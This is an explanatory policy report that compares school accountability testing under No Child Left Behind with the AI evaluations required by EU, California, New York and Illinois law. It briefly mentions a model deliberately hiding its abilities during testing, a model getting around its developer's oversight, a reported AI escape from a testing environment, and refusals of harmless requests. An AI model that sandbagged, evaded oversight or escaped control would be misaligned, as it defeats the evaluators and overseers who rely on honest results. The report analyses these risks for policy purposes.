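# Lessons from School Accountability Testing for Legally Required AI Evaluations

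## The basics of school accountability tests and AI evaluations

Accountability testing means using test results to reward, punish or publicly rate the institution responsible for the test-takers. Governments have judged schools this way for decades, and researchers have studied how it affected teaching and scores. More recently, some laws have begun to require artificial intelligence (AI) developers to assess their most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

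### How No Child Left Behind worked

President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act on January 8, 2002. Under the law, a state had to test its pupils and rate its schools on the results if it wanted grants from Title I, the largest federal programme for schools, which was meant for disadvantaged children. Few people expected any state to give up the grants.

*National Assessment of Title I* (Stullich, Eisner and colleagues, 2006) sets out the main provisions. Each state had to test all pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once more in grades 10 to 12. Science tests came later, at three points in a pupil's schooling. The states chose their own tests and their own cut scores, which separate passing from failing or one rating from the next. The most important cut score marked the level called "proficient". According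 to *Educational Testing*, by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, federal officials could not reject a state's plan over its particular standards or questions. A pupil rated proficient in one state could therefore be rated below proficient in another.

Every state set yearly targets for the share of pupils who had to be proficient, rising to 100% in the school year 2013–14. The targets applied to the school as a whole and separately to its low-income pupils, pupils with disabilities, pupils still learning English and each major racial or ethnic group. The school also had to test 95% of its pupils overall and in each group, so that it could not improve its figures by keeping weak pupils at home. A school with five such groups had 12 score targets, one in reading and one in mathematics for each group and for the whole school, and another 12 targets for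 participation. A school normally had to meet every target to make "adequate yearly progress" that year.

The law had an exception called safe harbour, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*. A group that missed its target still passed if the share of its pupils below proficient had fallen by at least a tenth since the year before. If 40% of a school's low-income pupils fell short one year, the group would pass the next year if no more than 36% did.

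Penalties grew with each year of missed targets. After two years in a row, the district had to offer every pupil a transfer to another school and provide the transport. After a third year, it also had to offer low-income pupils extra tutoring. After a fourth, it had to take a "corrective action" from a list that included replacing staff and imposing a new curriculum. In the fifth year, the district had to start planning to restructure the school, which could mean replacing most of the staff, reopening it as a charter school or handing it to the state. The penalties ended only if the school met its targets for two years in a row. States had to rate all their public schools, but federal law required these penalties only for schools that took Title I money. The Congressional Research Service reported that about 35% of public schools missed their targets in 2007–08, with state figures ranging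 from 7% to 80%.

The final goal looked unattainable early on. Stullich and colleagues projected trends in low-income elementary pupils' reading for 11 states with consistent figures, and only four were on course to reach 100% by the deadline. The federal government began to excuse states from the goal. Minnesota, for example, got a waiver in February 2012 from both the 100% goal and the penalties on schools, according to Minnesota Management & Budget's *Report to the Legislature* (2014).

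Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, signed on December 10, 2015. Education Week's *The Every Student Succeeds Act* (2015) called it "in many ways a U-turn" because it returned most decisions about consequences to the states. The act is still in force, and it hardly changed the testing, which covers the same grades and subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Elementary and Secondary Education Act (ESEA)* (2026) explains that each state now sets its own long-term goals and rates schools on several indicators, including test results, graduation rates and at least one measure of school quality. Each state must identify at least the lowest-performing 5% of its Title I schools, along with high schools that graduate fewer than 67% of their students. Those schools need an improvement plan, and if they do not improve within at most four years, the state must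 take stronger action of its own choosing.

Even these rules have begun to loosen. *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding* (Stone and Sawchuk, 2026) reported that Indiana may now base only 10% of a high school's rating on standardised tests and 10% on graduation. The other 80% can come from measures such as advanced courses and workforce credentials. The U.S. Department of Education says Arkansas has since received a waiver that lets it simplify its rating system too.

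### A test as a sample

A year's mathematics curriculum contains more facts and skills than one test can cover. Together they make up the domain of the test, and a test of 40 questions samples them. The sample is useful mainly as evidence about the whole domain, since a pupil who can answer 70% of the questions can probably do about 70% of the rest. That conclusion holds only if the questions still represent the domain after pupils and teachers have prepared for the test.

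An invented example shows how quickly coaching can make a test score misleading. A pupil knows 1,000 of the 2,000 facts in a domain, and a test covers 40 of the 2,000, chosen at random, so the pupil can expect 20 right answers. A teacher who has studied past papers correctly guesses ten facts that will be on the test and that the pupil doesn't know, and drills them. The pupil's score rises from 50% to 75%, while their knowledge of the domain rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

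Practising a familiar style of question can have a similar effect even when nobody guesses the content. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (2003), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the education researcher Lorrie Shepard described a test that showed third graders three ice cream cones and asked them to circle one-third. The district's practice sheets had the same question with three umbrellas. Shepard wrote that many children who practise only in this way cannot then circle two-thirds of nine Popsicle sticks. She also described a randomised experiment in which Marilyn Koczor trained children to convert either Roman numerals to Arabic or Arabic numerals to Roman. Half of each group then took a test in the direction they had practised, and half took one in the other direction. Those tested in the unpractised direction scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

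Teaching to the test, meaning preparation aimed at a test's particular content or format, is not always a waste of time. Shepard argued that if the questions cover the full curriculum, teaching their content does no great harm, although drilling pupils only in multiple-choice answers still might. But few tests are that broad. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor who has studied score gains for three decades, told Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, that a test is "very small and incomplete", and that teachers who spend more time on it have less time for important material it leaves out.

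### A test that nobody prepares for

The United States also has a test that teachers have very little reason to prepare for, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). This federal programme has run since 1969 and tests representative samples of pupils, mainly in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each pupil answers only a portion of the questions, so the full set can cover much more of the domain than one child could get through in a sitting. NAEP produces results for the country, states and some large city districts, but not for individual pupils or schools, so nobody can reward or punish a school for its score. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) point out in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that the people who give the test have no stake in the outcome either.

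No Child Left Behind required every state receiving Title I funds to take part in NAEP reading and mathematics tests every two years, in grades 4 and 8, and current law keeps the requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, an unstated purpose was to confirm the trends that states reported from their own tests. NAEP is an imperfect check because it does not follow any one state's curriculum, so a state could make real progress on material that NAEP barely covers. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, though Klein and colleagues expected any loss of effort to stay about constant from year to year, which would leave the trend intact.

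Comparing gains on two tests takes a common unit, because a point on one scale is not worth a point on another. Researchers use the effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the average score rises by 4 points on a state test with a standard deviation of 10, and by 3.5 points on NAEP, with a standard deviation of 35. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation gives effect sizes of 0.4 and 0.1, so the gain on the state test is four times as large. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite an effect size of about 0.25 for the difference in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee. They preferred effect sizes to the percentage of pupils who pass, because that percentage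 depends on where officials put the cut score and does not reflect any change among pupils far above or below it.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the American social scientist Donald Campbell gave a general explanation of why test scores can stop reflecting what students know. According to Campbell's law, the more people use any "quantitative social indicator" to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

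Campbell applied this to schools, arguing that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", the scores lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers too. One example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling children and earned more the further each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed the goal was to raise scores on that test.

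People often confuse Campbell's law with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. The blogger alexwlchan writes in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* that Goodhart's law is about the value of the measure, while Campbell's is about the pressure and corruption that the measure causes.

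The difference matters in practice. If a school drops science lessons to drill arithmetic, its arithmetic score becomes a worse guide to what pupils know, which is Goodhart's point. The pupils have also lost their science lessons, even if officials later ignore the score. But Goodhart's law can apply even where nobody has misbehaved. A ministry that picks the top 20 of 1,000 schools on one year's results will pick some that were just lucky. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) accordingly gives the designer of a measure two separate jobs, choosing one closer to the true goal and stopping people from exploiting whatever gap remains.

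### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is also a test made of sample tasks. It tests a model, which is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. Models can answer questions, write code or carry out work on a computer. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including dangerous things. A safety evaluation measures how the model behaves or how well its safeguards work.

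Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The evaluator first designs tasks with a clear outcome, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer and finding a string of text hidden there. The model gets instructions, tools such as a command line, and a limit on time or cost, and it usually works inside an isolated network. The model can respond differently to the same instructions, so the evaluator runs each task several times. A short program checks whether the model found the hidden text. When a program can't score a task, an expert or a second model grades the work against written criteria. The evaluator then compares the result with a threshold set in advance, or with how well human specialists do on the same tasks.

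An evaluation's score depends on how the evaluation is run and how the results are counted. Suppose a model attempts each of 50 tasks ten times and succeeds in 200 of the 500 attempts. Its success rate is 40%. If it solved 35 of the tasks at least once, the same runs also support a figure of 70%, which may be more relevant for an attacker who can try ten times. Better instructions, better tools or extra training might raise both figures. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation". Without it, a model may get a low score only because nobody tried very hard to get a higher one.

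In a safety evaluation, the evaluator might send the model several hundred requests for help with something harmful, some plain and some disguised, and count the refusals. A matching set of harmless requests shows whether the model also refuses things it should not. To test behaviour, the evaluator might set up a simulated office, give the model a job it could finish faster by breaking a rule, and read the record of what it did. The results can differ sharply from those of a capability evaluation, because a model that can write an attack may still refuse to, so evaluators often measure dangerous capabilities on a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

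### Who plays which part

The table pairs the parts in a school accountability system with those in an AI evaluation.

| Part | School accountability | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | Pupil | Model |
| Institution that answers for the result | School | Developer |
| Authority that requires the test | State, under federal conditions | Regulator |
| Domain | The state's curriculum | A dangerous ability, or a kind of behaviour |
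| Preparation | Teaching | Training |
| Author of the test | State, usually with a testing company | Developer, outside evaluator or government institute |
| Person who gives the test | Often the pupils' own teacher | Often the developer's own staff |

Schools and developers are in the same row, but they have very different powers over the test-taker. A public school mostly takes the children who live nearby and can change what they know only by teaching them for some hours a day. A developer builds the test-taker, choosing the data the model learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. It can make several versions, test each in private and alter whichever it means to release. It can also copy a model exactly, so that the same test-taker can take the same test a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts.

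## What the law requires AI developers to test

"Mandatory evaluation" can mean three things in AI law. A testing duty requires a developer to test its model. A framework duty requires it to publish and follow its own safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. An audit duty requires it to hire an outsider to check that it has kept its promises.

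The difference matters most when the developer's promises are weak. Suppose a developer's framework commits it only to testing for biological weapons risk by asking each new model 20 textbook questions about viruses. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer followed its framework, but the answers would show little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A testing duty could produce better evidence, but only if the law or a regulator required a better test.

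Among the European Union (EU) and American laws passed so far, only the EU's AI Act requires testing. California already requires developers to have a safety framework. New York will require one from January 1, 2027, and Illinois from January 1, 2028. Illinois will also require audits from that date, which none of the other three laws do.

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must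 also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The act does not list the tests or set a pass mark. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the act's requirements, while one that doesn't has to satisfy the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

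Signatories must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The code requires developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. In testing, developers must put enough effort into elicitation and make it unlikely that the model is deliberately hiding its ability. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

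The results go to the Commission's AI Office in a report due by the time the model goes on sale. The public gets a summary only where that would help assess or reduce the risks.

Under the act, companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for neglecting their duties. A bad result does not by itself break the law. But the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

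### California

California's framework duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A dangerous model can therefore fall outside those duties if it comes from a smaller company or was trained with less computing power.

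The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

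A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, several of which concern testing. The framework must describe how the developer approaches setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them, how it reviews the assessments before deciding to release a model, and how it uses outside parties to assess risk. It must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

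California's SB 53 does not specify which tests are good enough or what level of danger is unacceptable. Under No Child Left Behind, each state wrote the test and set the passing score for its schools. Under SB 53, the developer does both for its own model, so the testing the law requires depends largely on what the developer has promised.

Say a developer has promised in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60%. If it skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. If the model scores 80% and the developer adds the safeguards before release, it has complied. The developer can also raise the threshold to 90%, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state government's approval for the change.

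Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. The developer separately sends summaries of its assessments of models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

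The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework. It can also be liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That last rule is the closest SB 53 comes to banning faked test results. The law does not penalize a developer for honestly reporting a worrying result, and it does not let the state stop a release.

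### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's list of ten topics, its size thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while in California it need only describe how it "approaches" them.

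The larger difference is that New York is creating a specialist regulator, an office inside its Department of Financial Services that the large developers will pay for. The office can write rules to carry out the law and can consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

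A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is a little like a licence, but the RAISE Act lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not include test results. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day.

### Illinois

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that Illinois was the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

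Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, and the Illinois framework covers the same ten topics. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028. Its penalties match New York's.

From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

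In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting rules, describe any material departures from them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. SB 315 does not require the auditor to test a model or assess the quality of the tests the developer promised. This is like a school inspector checking that an exam took place as announced without having to read the questions.

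Even so, an audit would make it harder for a developer to promise a test and then quietly drop it, which outsiders in California have few ways to detect. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Failing to have an audit is a violation. A critical audit carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer violated its own framework.

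### Federal practice in the United States

No federal statute requires developers to test their models for these dangers. Since 2025 the Trump administration has mostly tried to remove rules it considers burdensome. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces that policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

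However, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has no authority of its own to order a developer to change a model or hold it back.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

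*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework. A developer could therefore lose the ability to offer a model without breaking any testing law, and outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision.

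Other federal demands also rest on voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump published an accord of safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that began work in October, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

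By December the task force had set a deadline of December 31 for the companies to hire external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the deadline and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to that timetable, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois requires any. But the Illinois law specifies what its auditors must examine and publish, and a developer that ignores it can be fined.

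### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would turn parts of this practice into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

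The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three and has changed the most. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then introduced a bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports. In a press release from Trahan's office, Representative Houchin supported the bill by citing an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards and relies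 on independent organisations for checks.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow.

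Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three, but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. SAFE would also come closest of the three to the school model, with a public authority setting the standard and testing against it. Its sponsors have little time, because bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

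### The regimes compared

The table covers the enacted laws and current federal practice. The Illinois entries on frameworks and audits apply from 2028.

| Decision | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | Illinois | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of duty | Testing; the code adds a framework | Framework | Framework and audit | None in statute |
| Whose models count | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California and New York | The most capable models, by agreement or government request |
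| Who chooses the tests | Developer, within the code's rules on risks and quality | Developer | Developer | Government, for its own tests |
| Who sets the pass mark | Developer, though the Commission can step in | Developer | Developer | No published standard |
| Who gives the test | Developer and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can test too | Developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Same as California and New York | CAISI, alongside developers' own testing |
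| Who sees the results | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public summary; the state receives summaries on internal use | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Government and developer |
| Who checks the developer's account | AI Office | No outside check required | Independent auditor, every year | External auditors, under a voluntary accord |
| What can follow | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | Withdrawal under export controls, as in June 2026 |

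## Deciding what consequences to attach to results

A government that requires a test must also decide what happens after a bad result. Under No Child Left Behind, schools faced penalties that grew harsher each year. Scores on state tests often rise under such pressure, but schools have a strong incentive to raise those particular scores. To find out whether pupils benefited, researchers have looked at outcomes that schools weren't rewarded for, including NAEP scores, college degrees, earnings and arrests.

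### What penalties did for learning

No Child Left Behind covered every state at once, so there were no unaffected states to use for comparison. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob instead compared states that had already attached consequences to school test results in the 1990s with states that had not, because the federal law changed less for the first group. If consequences raised achievement, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the states where consequences were new.

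Dee and Jacob estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points by 2007, an effect size of 0.23, with gains among both weak and strong pupils. Their estimates were positive for eighth-grade mathematics and fourth-grade reading and negative for eighth-grade reading, but none of these differed reliably from zero. They were also unsure of their reading estimates, partly because they had only two eighth-grade reading tests from before the law. They found no effect on science scores, and so no sign that the mathematics gain had come at the expense of science.

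These figures come from the National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011), an expert committee's review that included only studies able to separate the effect of incentives from other causes. The committee averaged Dee and Jacob's four results and got an effect of 0.08, with 0.17 in mathematics and 0.00 in reading. An earlier analysis of 14 studies, most of them about state systems in the 1990s, also found an average effect of 0.08. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, equates this to moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. This effect is about a third of that of small classes in Tennessee.

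The committee found worse results when the penalty fell on pupils. Many states refused a diploma to anyone who failed an exit exam. According to the National Research Council, these exams lowered the graduation rate by about 2 percentage points and did not raise achievement.

Another question is whether publishing schools' results would have been enough without penalties. In *Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance?*, Hanushek and Raymond (2004) used the fact that states introduced their accountability systems at different times. Only 12 states had one in 1996, and 39 did by 2000. For each state, they measured how much NAEP scores grew between fourth grade and eighth grade four years later, and compared periods with and without accountability. Growth was about 3.5 points higher when states attached consequences to results. When states only published report cards, it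 was less than 1 point higher, which could easily have been chance.

Hanushek and Raymond express the gain for white pupils as 0.22 standard deviations, but they divided by the spread of state averages, which is much narrower than the spread of individual pupils' scores. On the scale Dee and Jacob used, 3.5 points is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Hispanic pupils gained most and Black pupils least, so the gap between Black and white pupils widened.

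Evidence from Britain is more favourable to publishing results. Wales stopped publishing tables of school results while England continued. *A natural experiment in school accountability*, by Burgess, Wilson and Worth, found that Welsh schools then became markedly less effective than English ones, except for the top quarter of schools. According to a University of Bristol summary, the average loss was two grades per pupil per year in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. However, the tables had publicised GCSE results, so Welsh pupils may have lost some exam preparation as well as some learning.

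Publishing results also has an effect only if somebody uses them. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020), a think-tank brief that favours keeping accountability, accepts that data alone has no direct effect on schools, but says parents, campaigners and researchers can use it. Many parents don't. The brief notes that 90% of parents think their child is working at grade level, while tests show that far fewer children are.

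### Avoiding the lowest rating and chasing a higher one

Schools can differ widely around an average of 0.08. The best evidence on those differences comes from Texas, whose system in the 1990s was a model for No Child Left Behind. Texas rated every school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. A high school's rating depended mainly on the share of its tenth graders who passed state exams, using the subject and pupil group with the lowest pass rate. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. A Recognized rating required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. Newspapers printed the ratings, and a Low-Performing school could face layoffs or closure, though the state rarely took those steps.

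In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2013) used the rising pass-rate requirement to isolate the effect of accountability pressure. They predicted each pupil's chance of passing from eighth-grade scores and family background. They then combined these predictions into an expected pass rate, with a margin of error, for each group in each school, and used the results to calculate the school's chance of getting each rating.

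Suppose a school's weakest group has an expected pass rate of 35%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. In 1996, the group needed a 30% pass rate for the school to avoid the lowest rating, so the school was almost certainly safe. In 1997 the group needed 35%, so the school had an even chance of getting the lowest rating. Its pupils were much the same in both years, but its staff were under much more pressure in 1997. The researchers made this comparison across Texas for pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999, and followed them to age 25.

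They took two precautions against misleading results. They counted each pupil under the first high school they attended, so a school could not improve its figures by pushing pupils out. They also looked at schools where one group would have put the school at risk if it had been large enough to count towards the rating. Those schools faced no extra pressure, and their pupils showed almost no effect.

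Pupils whose school was at risk of the lowest rating were 0.6 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college and 0.37 points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree. They also earned about 1% more at age 25, but this result was the least certain and not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. In the main version, all the gains went to pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Their chance of earning a degree rose by 1.3 points, or 30% of the average for such pupils, and they earned about $300 a year more.

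Pupils under this kind of pressure do seem to have learned more. They took more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the state exam. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for the extra courses, the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappeared.

Schools within reach of a Recognized rating had the opposite effect on their weakest pupils. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, looks at pupils in these schools who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Their chance of going to a four-year college fell by 1.8 percentage points, and their chance of getting a degree fell by 0.7 points. They also earned $748 less a year at age 25. Stronger pupils neither gained nor lost. Fewer weak pupils attended these schools, so the gains and losses for weak pupils across Texas roughly cancelled out.

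The difference came from how easily each kind of school could keep weak pupils' scores out of the count. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade mathematics. About 90 had not, which was far too many to exclude, so the school had to teach them. Schools close to a Recognized rating had an average of 114 pupils in a year group and an 84% pass rate, so fewer than 20 had not passed. Some of these schools moved weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count, and the pupils then took less mathematics.

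A later study in South Carolina also found benefits at the bottom of the scale. It compared high schools that had just fallen into the lowest category, "Unsatisfactory", with schools that had narrowly escaped it. *School accountability yields long-term gains for students* (Danelski, 2025) reports that the study followed more than 54,000 pupils into their early thirties. Pupils from the Unsatisfactory schools were nearly 3 percentage points less likely to be arrested as adults, a reduction of 12%. Those schools had not spent much more or replaced many staff. An earlier version of the study, *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency* (Eren, Figlio and colleagues, 2023), found no clear effect at the top of the scale. South Carolina gave schools much less freedom than Texas to exempt pupils, which may be why ambitious schools there did no measurable harm.

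Education Next argues that governments should enforce a minimum standard, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and stop ranking schools above it. For AI, this favours a minimum standard for every model over a government award for the safest developer. But the minimum worked in Texas because schools had no easy way to reach it, and an AI developer might have one. Suppose a model must refuse at least 98% of 200 dangerous test requests but answers 6 of them. The developer could train it to refuse those 6 and close variants in an afternoon, leaving it just as willing to answer thousands of other dangerous requests. If the model had answered 120 of the 200, patching each one would be harder, and rebuilding the safeguards might be easier.

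### The options for an AI law

The mildest option is to make developers publish their results and let customers, investors and journalists decide how to respond. This rewards results that look good to those readers. The Welsh evidence suggests that publicity can change behaviour, but mainly behaviour that affects the published figure. A developer that chooses its own tests can pick ones on which its model does well. If nobody reads the results, the most likely outcome is very little change, which is what Hanushek and Raymond found for report cards.

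If a developer can be fined only for failing to test, it will probably deliver a test on time, but it may choose the cheapest version the law accepts. The National Research Council found that schools under pressure similarly shifted their teaching towards whatever counted, such as tested subjects and material that closely resembled the test. The advantage of this fine is that it doesn't penalize a bad score, so it gives the developer no reason to distort the score.

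A law can also require stronger safeguards after a bad result, such as better filters on dangerous requests or tighter limits on who can use the model. This rewards a developer for building safeguards, but also for scoring just below the level that triggers them. Schools faced a similar threshold at the pass mark, and some focused on pupils just short of it. A developer near the trigger might put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, or train the model on material that resembles the test.

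Blocking a model's release gives its developer the most to lose, so it creates the strongest motive to make the model safe, but also the strongest motive for every kind of distortion, including outright cheating. The nearest parallel is the school exit exam, which withheld diplomas from pupils who failed but did not lead pupils to learn more. That failure would matter less for AI, because exit exams were meant to make pupils learn, whereas blocking a dangerous model protects the public even if its developer learns nothing. The block protects the public only if the test correctly identifies dangerous models, and a block on public release alone would not stop the company from using the model internally.

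Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. As more schools missed their targets under No Child Left Behind, the federal government excused whole states from the consequences. Officials could find it just as hard to block a model that thousands of businesses are waiting for. The threat worked in Texas even though the state seldom carried it out, but it might not have worked if schools had been sure the state never would.

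### Bad results and dishonest ones

Penalising bad results makes it more tempting to hide them. A law with heavy penalties for bad results therefore needs even heavier ones to deter lying about them, unless the lie is very likely to be caught.

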